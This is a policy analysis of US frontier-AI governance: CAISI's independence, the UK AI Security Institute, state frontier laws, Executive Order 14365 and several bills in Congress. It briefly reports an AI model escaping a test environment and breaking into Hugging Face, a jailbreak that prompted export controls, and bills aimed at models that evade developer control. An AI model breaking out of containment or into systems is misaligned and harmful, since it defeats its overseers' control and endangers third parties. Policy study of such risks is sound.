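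Selective publication can distort the record further. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds four dangerous ones in each group. It publishes all its results for the Chinese models but only the reassuring ones for the American models. Readers then see four dangerous models out of ten from China and none out of six from the United States, though every report is true. CAISI's recent output has a milder form of this imbalance. The Kimi K3 report names the Chinese models but averages the best American ones without naming them, whereas the 2024 evaluations named Claude and o1. The reason may be innocent, such as confidentiality terms in the agreements with developers.

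If the staff registered every test when they began it, an overseer could see which ones they didn't publish. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. Archived copies of web pages would show deletions like the one in May.

Officials can also cite an unpublished test to support a decision, as Kessler did when he pointed to CAISI to defend the order on Anthropic's models. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. Both accounts could be true if officials cited the test after deciding on other grounds. The members of Congress who heard Kessler could not tell whether this had happened, because they had not seen the results.

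Staffing decisions influence the centre more slowly. The administration had a reasonable concern about Burns, who would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. The usual remedy is to keep the person out of those tests. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, is the centre's head of AI safety, so past work at a leading developer does not by itself rule someone out. The remaining staff could reasonably conclude that a connection with a disfavoured company is dangerous, and might soften a finding that seems to help one. An overseer could check the dates of appointments and departures, the length of vacancies and any written reasons for a dismissal. Caution among the people who stay leaves almost no evidence, though the overseer could interview former employees and compare drafts with the published versions.

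A budget cut is the easiest way of influencing the centre to detect, because Congress publishes appropriations. Its effects are harder to see, since a centre short of money tests fewer models without anyone having chosen which to leave out. An overseer would need a list of the tests that staff proposed but could not afford. That list may also show that Congress is partly responsible, since it gives CAISI only $10 million a year.

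In August the Commerce Department weakened its scientific integrity policy, which its scientists could have used against some of this pressure. According to a senator's letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a revision on 19 August removed commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, as well as a provision for independent review of methods. The dispute mainly concerns the Census Bureau, but the policy covers all of the department's agencies, and Wyden (2026) named NIST among those whose data the public relies on. Nobody has shown that officials used the change against CAISI, but an employee told to delay a report can no longer cite the old commitment.

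Nearly all these traces are in the executive branch's own files, so they help only overseers who can obtain them. Zoe Lofgren is the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. In October she wrote to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The committee's majority could issue a subpoena, but Lofgren leads the minority.

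### The case for closeness and secrecy

Some people think the move towards the White House might bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reported. An office several levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to overlook. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across agencies, and CAISI was not among the participants. If the president's advisers rely on the centre, its findings may reach them before they make a decision, and good researchers may want to work there.

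The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. According to the senior Commerce official, Kratsios and Cairncross have helped manage the centre since about April. In that time it lost a director and published less, and in November it still had no permanent leader. Its influence may have grown in ways outsiders cannot see, particularly in the secret reviews of new models.

The case for secrecy is stronger. As with jailbreaks, published details could help attackers, and foreign spies would learn which company to steal from if the centre published a score for an unreleased model. The Pentagon made a similar argument when it removed years of reports by its weapons-testing office from the public internet. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing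 reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is real, because facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

But the Kimi K3 report gave scores and described the tests without explaining how to carry out an attack, so some kinds of result are safe to publish. A need for secrecy explains the June instruction better than it explains the May deletion, which removed news of agreements rather than test results.

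The NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not take money from the developers. Because the Pentagon would fund these assessors, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

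### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its legal position is about as weak as CAISI's.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly funding | $10 million | About eight times as much |
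| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Statute of its own | None | None |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Elected body that can question its minister | Congress, in hearings | Parliament, in the chamber and in committees |

Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, probably because Transformer also counts a loan that raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year.

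The British institute appears to have more effect than CAISI. Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6 and the Mythos and Fable models. This is imperfect evidence, because developers choose what to include in these documents. The institute also supplies research to British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

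The UK's AI Security Institute is at least as close to political power as CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So closeness to the head of government and the security services does not by itself stop a testing body from publishing.

Other differences probably matter more. A larger budget lets the institute test more models and recruit people AI companies also want to hire. British civil servants have a statutory duty of impartiality, and the law generally requires departments to recruit them on merit, so a minister would find it difficult to remove a tester because of where they used to work. The technology secretary sits in Parliament, where MPs of any party can ask about a suppressed report. A Commons committee can also call the institute's leaders to give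 evidence.

None of this makes the institute legally independent. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Parliament did not have to vote on either change. A minister could restrict its publications in the same way. The institute has also not yet produced a finding that badly embarrasses the prime minister who relies on its advice, which would be the hardest test of its independence. That independence depends on money, staff rules and the habit of publishing, and a government that wanted a quieter institute could cut its funding and discourage publishing fairly quickly.

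Writing CAISI into law, as some members of Congress propose, would make it harder to abolish or redirect. After *Trump v. Slaughter* a statute might not protect its director from dismissal, but it could require the centre to register its tests and publish results by a deadline. Such a duty has limits. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports online, but reading them now requires a login with a military identity card, and Hegseth's department has cut the office's staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could still cite a specific legal obligation when they protested in August. When Khanna wrote to Lutnick about CAISI the same month, he had no comparable duty to cite and could only ask for the Commerce Department's reasons.

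## State AI laws and the executive order against them

While CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, California, New York and Illinois have imposed legal duties on frontier developers, and the officials who enforce them do not work for the president. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, although Congress had not passed a law overriding them.

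### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. A developer above the law's revenue threshold must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Each company chooses its own safety measures, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

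Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives the incident reports. Large developers must also send it confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry most large developers more than a single fine.

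New York took longer to settle its law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the text lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It borrows key definitions from California. Developers must file disclosures, and the largest must also publish and follow a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

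Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after a nearly unanimous vote. It closely resembles the other two laws in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), except that it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies also lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

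| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who can fill in the details | Mainly the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Partly private auditors |

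### How much the statutes leave open

The three legislatures made different choices about how much discretion to give officials. California's legislature kept the power to change SB 53's definitions, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend updates. Officials therefore cannot, on their own, extend the law to a company they dislike.

New York gave its new office power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is in the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers. It can update requirements without waiting for legislators, and the governor appoints the department's head, so a new governor could change its policy. In the delegation model, New York accepts some risk of bias in return for expertise.

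Illinois relies more on auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, as accounting firms have shown. California may provide part of the remedy. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on state oversight of AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Mondaq's *California's 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026).

In all three states, companies still set most of their own safety standards. A developer can write a weak framework and easily comply with it, and an auditor who checks the developer against that framework cannot object that it is weak. A legislature could set minimum safeguards, but it would have to know which ones work.

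Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a way to collect that evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and the state checks the disclosures. The report finds that SB 53 leaves important choices open despite its fixed thresholds, including how much detail companies' frameworks should include and how officials should sort incident reports. The few people who know enough to interpret such a law often move between the state and the companies it covers. One member of the report's writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

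### What Executive Order 14365 does

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups, and that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models or regulating beyond their borders. He wanted Congress to pass a single, light national standard. Until it did, the order gave federal agencies three main ways to press the states:

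- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the president's policy.
- **A list.** The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- **Money.** States on the list would lose part of their share of a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider making grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law.

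The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. It told the FTC to explain when a state law requiring changes to a model's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The president's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

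The executive order does not cancel any state law. The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and an executive order is none of these. An agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it, and after *Loper Bright* judges decide that question without deferring to the agency. Lawyers have described the FTC theory as untested, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). The order withholds broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

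A court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Challengers can argue that a law unduly burdens interstate commerce, but that argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. A free-speech claim might do better against SB 53, because the law makes companies publish statements about contested risks. California could answer that the law mostly requires companies to describe their own practices.

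The White House can also put pressure on states without suing them. In February 2026 it sent Utah a one-page memo calling a state bill on frontier models "unfixable", according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). The bill would have made large developers publish safety and child-protection plans. Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, had said before the memo that a national policy should come through Congress, "where there's transparency, debate, collaboration". The memo contained no legal reasons and, like the requests to OpenAI, left courts nothing to review. Utah's Republican legislature has more reason than a Democratic one to worry about displeasing the president.

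### The court record

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. But the government missed the March deadline for publishing the list of onerous laws, the conditions on broadband money and the FTC's statement, as Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) noted.

The first court fight began on 9 April, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law due to take effect on 30 June. The law required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or medical care, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The company argued that the law would make it rewrite the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's views on fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct beyond its borders, because the law applied to any system that affected even one resident. The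 court let the Justice Department join the case two weeks later, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

The department made a narrower claim than the order had suggested, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while letting them treat groups differently to increase diversity. Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle* reported that the department called this its first constitutional challenge in an AI case. A judge could accept the argument without deciding whether states may regulate AI at all, so a federal victory would have posed little threat to SB 53.

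By mid-July Colorado had repealed the law, which left little for a judge to block. The federal government can count the repeal as a success, but Governor Jared Polis had signed the law reluctantly in 2024 and had long worried that it would drive companies away. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal in July still singled out the Colorado law.

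In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and many people would count this ban among them.

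There is no public sign of a federal suit against any of the three frontier laws. In June the White House had given no indication that it was suing states or withholding money, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In October the department folded its task force on state AI laws into a broader one that also pursues foreign spies and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group inherited the old one's cases.

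### The broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion broadband programme in 2021. About $21 billion remains after states planned their networks, partly because the administration cut construction costs. States had expected to spend much of it on related needs, such as telehealth and job training. The order would deny these "non-deployment funds" to states with onerous AI laws.

In September the Commerce Department announced a new round of construction but still had not said which states would lose money over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The department said it wanted to keep the focus on connecting homes. Later that month a bipartisan group of senators complained about the delay. New Hampshire, which has no frontier AI law, was still waiting for nearly $200 million, according to Keith's *Senators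 Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

The condition is legally doubtful. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the grant's purpose. The president is adding this one after Congress passed the programme, and a rural broadband grant has no obvious connection to safety rules for frontier models. Trump's lawyers evidently saw this problem, because the order tells the department to explain how varied state AI rules could undermine the broadband network. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter that Congress had deliberately let states choose how to spend the funds, so the department cannot limit that choice.

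A legally doubtful funding condition can influence states even before a court tests it, because legislators drafting an AI bill cannot tell how much funding it will cost them. But states do not always give in. In November, California accepted its broadband money while disputing federal conditions that affected its net neutrality rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). If the department did withhold money over an AI law, most of the people who lost training or telehealth would have had no part in passing that law.

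### One market and several rule-makers

The best argument for the order is that three states' laws affect people in the other 47, who cannot vote for the legislators who wrote them. A developer will not build a separate model for Illinois, so it will probably change its practices everywhere to satisfy an Illinois auditor, and voters in Ohio will live with the result, good or bad. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), though only about a fifth of Americans live there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that New York was a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

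Roberts's point in *Slaughter* about knowing whom to blame applies here too. Voters could hold a single federal rule-maker responsible both for a disaster and for being so cautious that it held back a useful model.

However, the Ohio voter also elects members of Congress, who can override state AI laws but have so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt to override state laws also failed. Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Members may have rejected those particular bans without endorsing what the states are doing, and some inaction is deadlock. Even so, under the Constitution state law stands until Congress displaces it. The executive order is an attempt to get part of the effect of a federal statute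 without a vote in Congress.

Some of the order's methods deserve more criticism than others. When the Justice Department asks a judge to strike down a state law, it has to give reasons in public, the state can answer, and the judge decides. An administration that believes a law is unconstitutional is entitled to sue. The broadband condition is harder to defend, because officials would be using money Congress granted for one purpose to undo unrelated laws passed by elected state legislators. The list also provides little accountability, because the order gives states no chance to contest being included.

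The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is stronger in some fields than in others. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, and a small company that sells hiring software could struggle to follow them all. The three frontier laws apply to only a few companies and have mostly the same requirements. A large developer could meet the main ones with one published framework, one annual audit and a system that reports every incident within 24 hours. But the burden could keep growing, because any large state can add a duty for the whole country and no state can remove another's.

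In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general proposed a compromise. They asked Congress for national rules on safety testing and incident reports, with public findings, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Congress would leave state AI laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules, as they already can with the federal children's online privacy law. This would not satisfy companies that want a single rulebook, since states could still add their own requirements. A version that barred states from adding requirements would give companies that rulebook and still let states enforce it, so a president friendly to the industry could not nullify the rules by declining to enforce them.

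### Overlap as a check and a source of confusion

Overlapping authority protects the public best when one government is unwilling to act. On 14 October, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). They relied on ordinary consumer-protection laws, so they did not need a new AI statute or federal permission. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had joined Trump in signing an accord that left AI companies to police themselves.

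State reporting could also give overseers a second source of information. If the White House keeps CAISI from publishing a worrying result about an American model, California may still learn of an incident involving the same model. But SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, is part of the governor's administration, so it could also withhold information for political reasons.

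The overlap also makes it hard to see who is responsible for acting. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's computers in 2028. The developer might report the incident to officials in three states and, if it chose, to CAISI and the NSA. Each might assume that another was dealing with it. California could fine the developer for reporting late or ignoring its own framework, but SB 53 gives no official the power to take a model off the market. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could have that effect with a letter, but it has published no criteria for sending one. After a disaster, state and federal officials could therefore each say that the other should have acted.

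## Bills in Congress that would delegate power over frontier AI

Congress has never passed a statute on who may stop a dangerous AI model, which is one reason state and federal officials could blame each other after a disaster. In 2026, members of Congress and at least one company drafted bills that would assign this power. The bills differ on which official should hold it, how serious the danger must be and whether state laws would remain in force. Recent Supreme Court decisions also affect the drafting, because judges are now more sceptical of vague grants of power.

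### What the courts let Congress hand over

In January 2024 the Supreme Court heard argument in *Loper Bright*, the case that ended forty years of deference to agencies' readings of statutes. Justice Kagan defended deference using the example of a future AI law. She argued that the law would have gaps because Congress cannot see far into the technology's future, and she doubted that Congress would want judges rather than experts to fill them.

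Six justices rejected her argument five months later. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that deciding what a statute means is a judge's job. But he wrote that Congress can still give an agency discretion by expressly telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within the authority Congress granted and reasoned properly.

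The ruling resolves Kagan's worry only for gaps that Congress notices. The FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 bills, would require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, but it doesn't define the phrase or require an official to define it. If a model escaped a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, a judge would decide whether that was a loss of control. The bill does require an official to write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification", and judges would largely have to respect those criteria.

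Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal under an old clean-air provision. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices held that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The dissenters argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs. A company challenging another export-control letter like the one in June could therefore invoke the doctrine, but its chances would be uncertain. A statute that explicitly granted the power would remove most of that uncertainty.

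The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can hand over, even in clear words. Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Court has struck down laws for lacking one only in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which some observers expected to revive the doctrine, the Court upheld the fees that phone companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress had set no maximum for the fees, but Justice Kagan's opinion for the six-to-three majority held that the statute made clear both the general policy and its boundaries. Almost any AI bill now in Congress would pass that test, though the dissent and Justice Gorsuch's separate opinion in *Slaughter* show that some justices would like a stricter one.

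Congress has less room to delegate power to private bodies than to agencies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for their competitors. In 1940 it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission approved them. The fees in *Consumers' Research* were set in a similar way to the 1940 prices, since a private company estimated the amounts but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the decision. A bill can therefore give private auditors a large role as long as a public official makes the final decision.

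### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned over $50 million in the previous year. The heaviest duties would begin at $500 million.

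Congress would set much of the detail itself. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and all covered developers would have to report critical incidents. The reporting deadlines and the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe are the same as in California's law. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so one lasting a year could cost $365 million. That would be 73 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company just above the higher revenue threshold.

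Officials would still make the most important judgement: how safe is safe enough. Under the draft, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a medical model would save 2,000 lives a year but might help someone cause an epidemic that kills 50,000. Counting only lives, the precautions would be acceptable if the yearly chance of the epidemic were below 4 per cent (2,000 ÷ 50,000). Experts could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 5, and nobody has the data to settle it. This calculation also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, which voters might care about more than the total.

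| Power in the June draft | Who holds it | Main limits | Narrow or broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is covered | Congress | Fixed numbers, on which CAISI may only recommend changes | Leaves officials none |
| Writing rules on how developers assess and limit risk | Commerce secretary | Public comment; the power expires after three years | Broad |
| Licensing private verifiers and revoking licences | CAISI's director | Listed grounds, plus a catch-all | Broad |
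| Ordering extra audits | CAISI's director | Four listed purposes; large developers only | Narrow |
| Charging fees | CAISI's director | Public comment; no more than the centre's costs | Narrow |
| Seeking fines and injunctions | Attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | A judge decides | Narrow |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Nobody, unless the developer has broken the act | | None |

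The most important provision, in the second row, would let the commerce secretary write regulations on the "thresholds" that apply to assessing and mitigating risk. A cautious secretary might use this power to standardise how companies report their own limits, while a bolder one might impose limits on them. The draft does not make clear which Congress intends, so a court would probably have to decide.

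The draft would establish CAISI in law and let it pay experts more than ordinary civil servants. It would also give the centre $100 million a year for three years, ten times its present funding. The director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy, but would be appointed by the commerce secretary, and the draft includes no protection against dismissal. The draft would also forbid any government from using information a company had voluntarily given the centre to regulate that company. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it could make the government's best evidence about a model useless in a case against its developer.

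From January 2028, Congress would receive yearly reports on incidents, with companies' names removed. CAISI's director would also have to report gaps in the centre's legal powers and recommend changes, which is a sensible way for the agency to tell Congress that its mandate is no longer adequate. Removing the names is a weakness, since committee members could not tell from the incident reports whether officials had been lenient with a particular company.

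The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", including small models on which the draft itself imposes no safety duties. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud, and rules on how people use AI once a developer has deployed it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office named two other California laws that the draft would wholly or partly displace, one on disclosing training data and one on watermarking AI content.

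The ban would expire after three years, along with the transparency duties, the audits and CAISI's new statutory basis. Audits need not begin until a year after enactment, so Congress would have about two years' experience of them when it decided whether to renew the law. But the shared deadline gives both sides a reason to bargain, because if the law lapsed, companies would lose their protection from state laws and safety advocates would lose the federal duties.

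The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its sweeping ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

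### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party. Its most demanding audits would apply only to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

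A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would replace CAISI's director as the main regulator. The under secretary would have to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks within 180 days, a broad power that the June draft only implied. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the law covers. Officials could therefore release companies from the law as the technology changed, but only Congress could extend it to a small developer that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

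The largest change would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could also issue a provisional order before completing the finding. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who defied one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

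The bill surrounds this power with procedure, which is easiest to see by applying it to the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models:

1. Commerce serves a provisional order on 12 June. It must state a preliminary basis, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would satisfy the department. If officials give no warning, they must explain in writing why there was no time.
2. Four congressional committees receive the order by 15 June, with a classified annex if necessary.
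3. Anthropic may ask the secretary to withdraw the order and must get an answer within 14 days. It has until 22 June to request a hearing, at which the department must show its evidence and bear the burden of proof.
4. The order lapses by 27 July unless the secretary has issued a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, is published with redactions, and needs fresh findings each time the secretary renews it.
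5. Anthropic can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days.

Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. But the actual controls ended after eighteen days, and the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaces it. Under the bill, a judge therefore could not have considered a non-constitutional challenge at any point in the episode. The hearing is a limited substitute for court review because the secretary either decides it or appoints the officer who conducts it.

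Under the bill, if the secretary has published methods for judging catastrophic risk, he must also apply them in a technical assessment before making a finding. Nothing requires him to publish any, and doing so would only add to his work, so a cautious department could choose not to.

One clause would make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. The clause might cover informal pressure, because it reaches actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But whether it applies depends on the government's stated or proven reason. Lutnick based the June letter on the risk from foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply, and a judge would have to decide whether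 that reason was the real one.

The bill would restrict state laws more narrowly than the draft would, but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the word "new" exempts laws already in force in California, New York and Illinois. Judges would decide that question, because the bill would not delegate it to the Commerce Department.

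Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but the committee's majority had not brought the bill to the floor by early December. On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would let stricter state laws stand and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The second change would close a gap in the bill as introduced, which would let the secretary act once a catastrophe was imminent but would not penalize a company for ignoring a bad assessment before then. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

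### A judge, a kill switch or a ban

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress. It again uses California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model at all, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

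Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement because it lost its two newest models because of a letter in June. If the company's account of the jailbreak behind that letter is right, the government would probably have failed the test. The idea is still a serious one, since a judge does not depend on the commerce secretary and can issue a temporary order within hours when the evidence is ready. When the evidence is not ready, the FRONTIER Act makes the company wait while officials build their case, whereas Anthropic's bill leaves the public exposed during that time. People who think a mistaken release is more dangerous than a mistaken shutdown have reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called Anthropic's version "weaker", but also "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

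Anthropic's bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the bill is consistent with that position only if it is strong. The Next Web reported that, after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

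The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends.

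*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would cover only systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the most capable systems would apparently be exempt in the months after release. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but that break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

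The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would permanently forbid companies to build or deploy "superintelligence", leaving officials no discretion to allow it. According to the magazine Reason, it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

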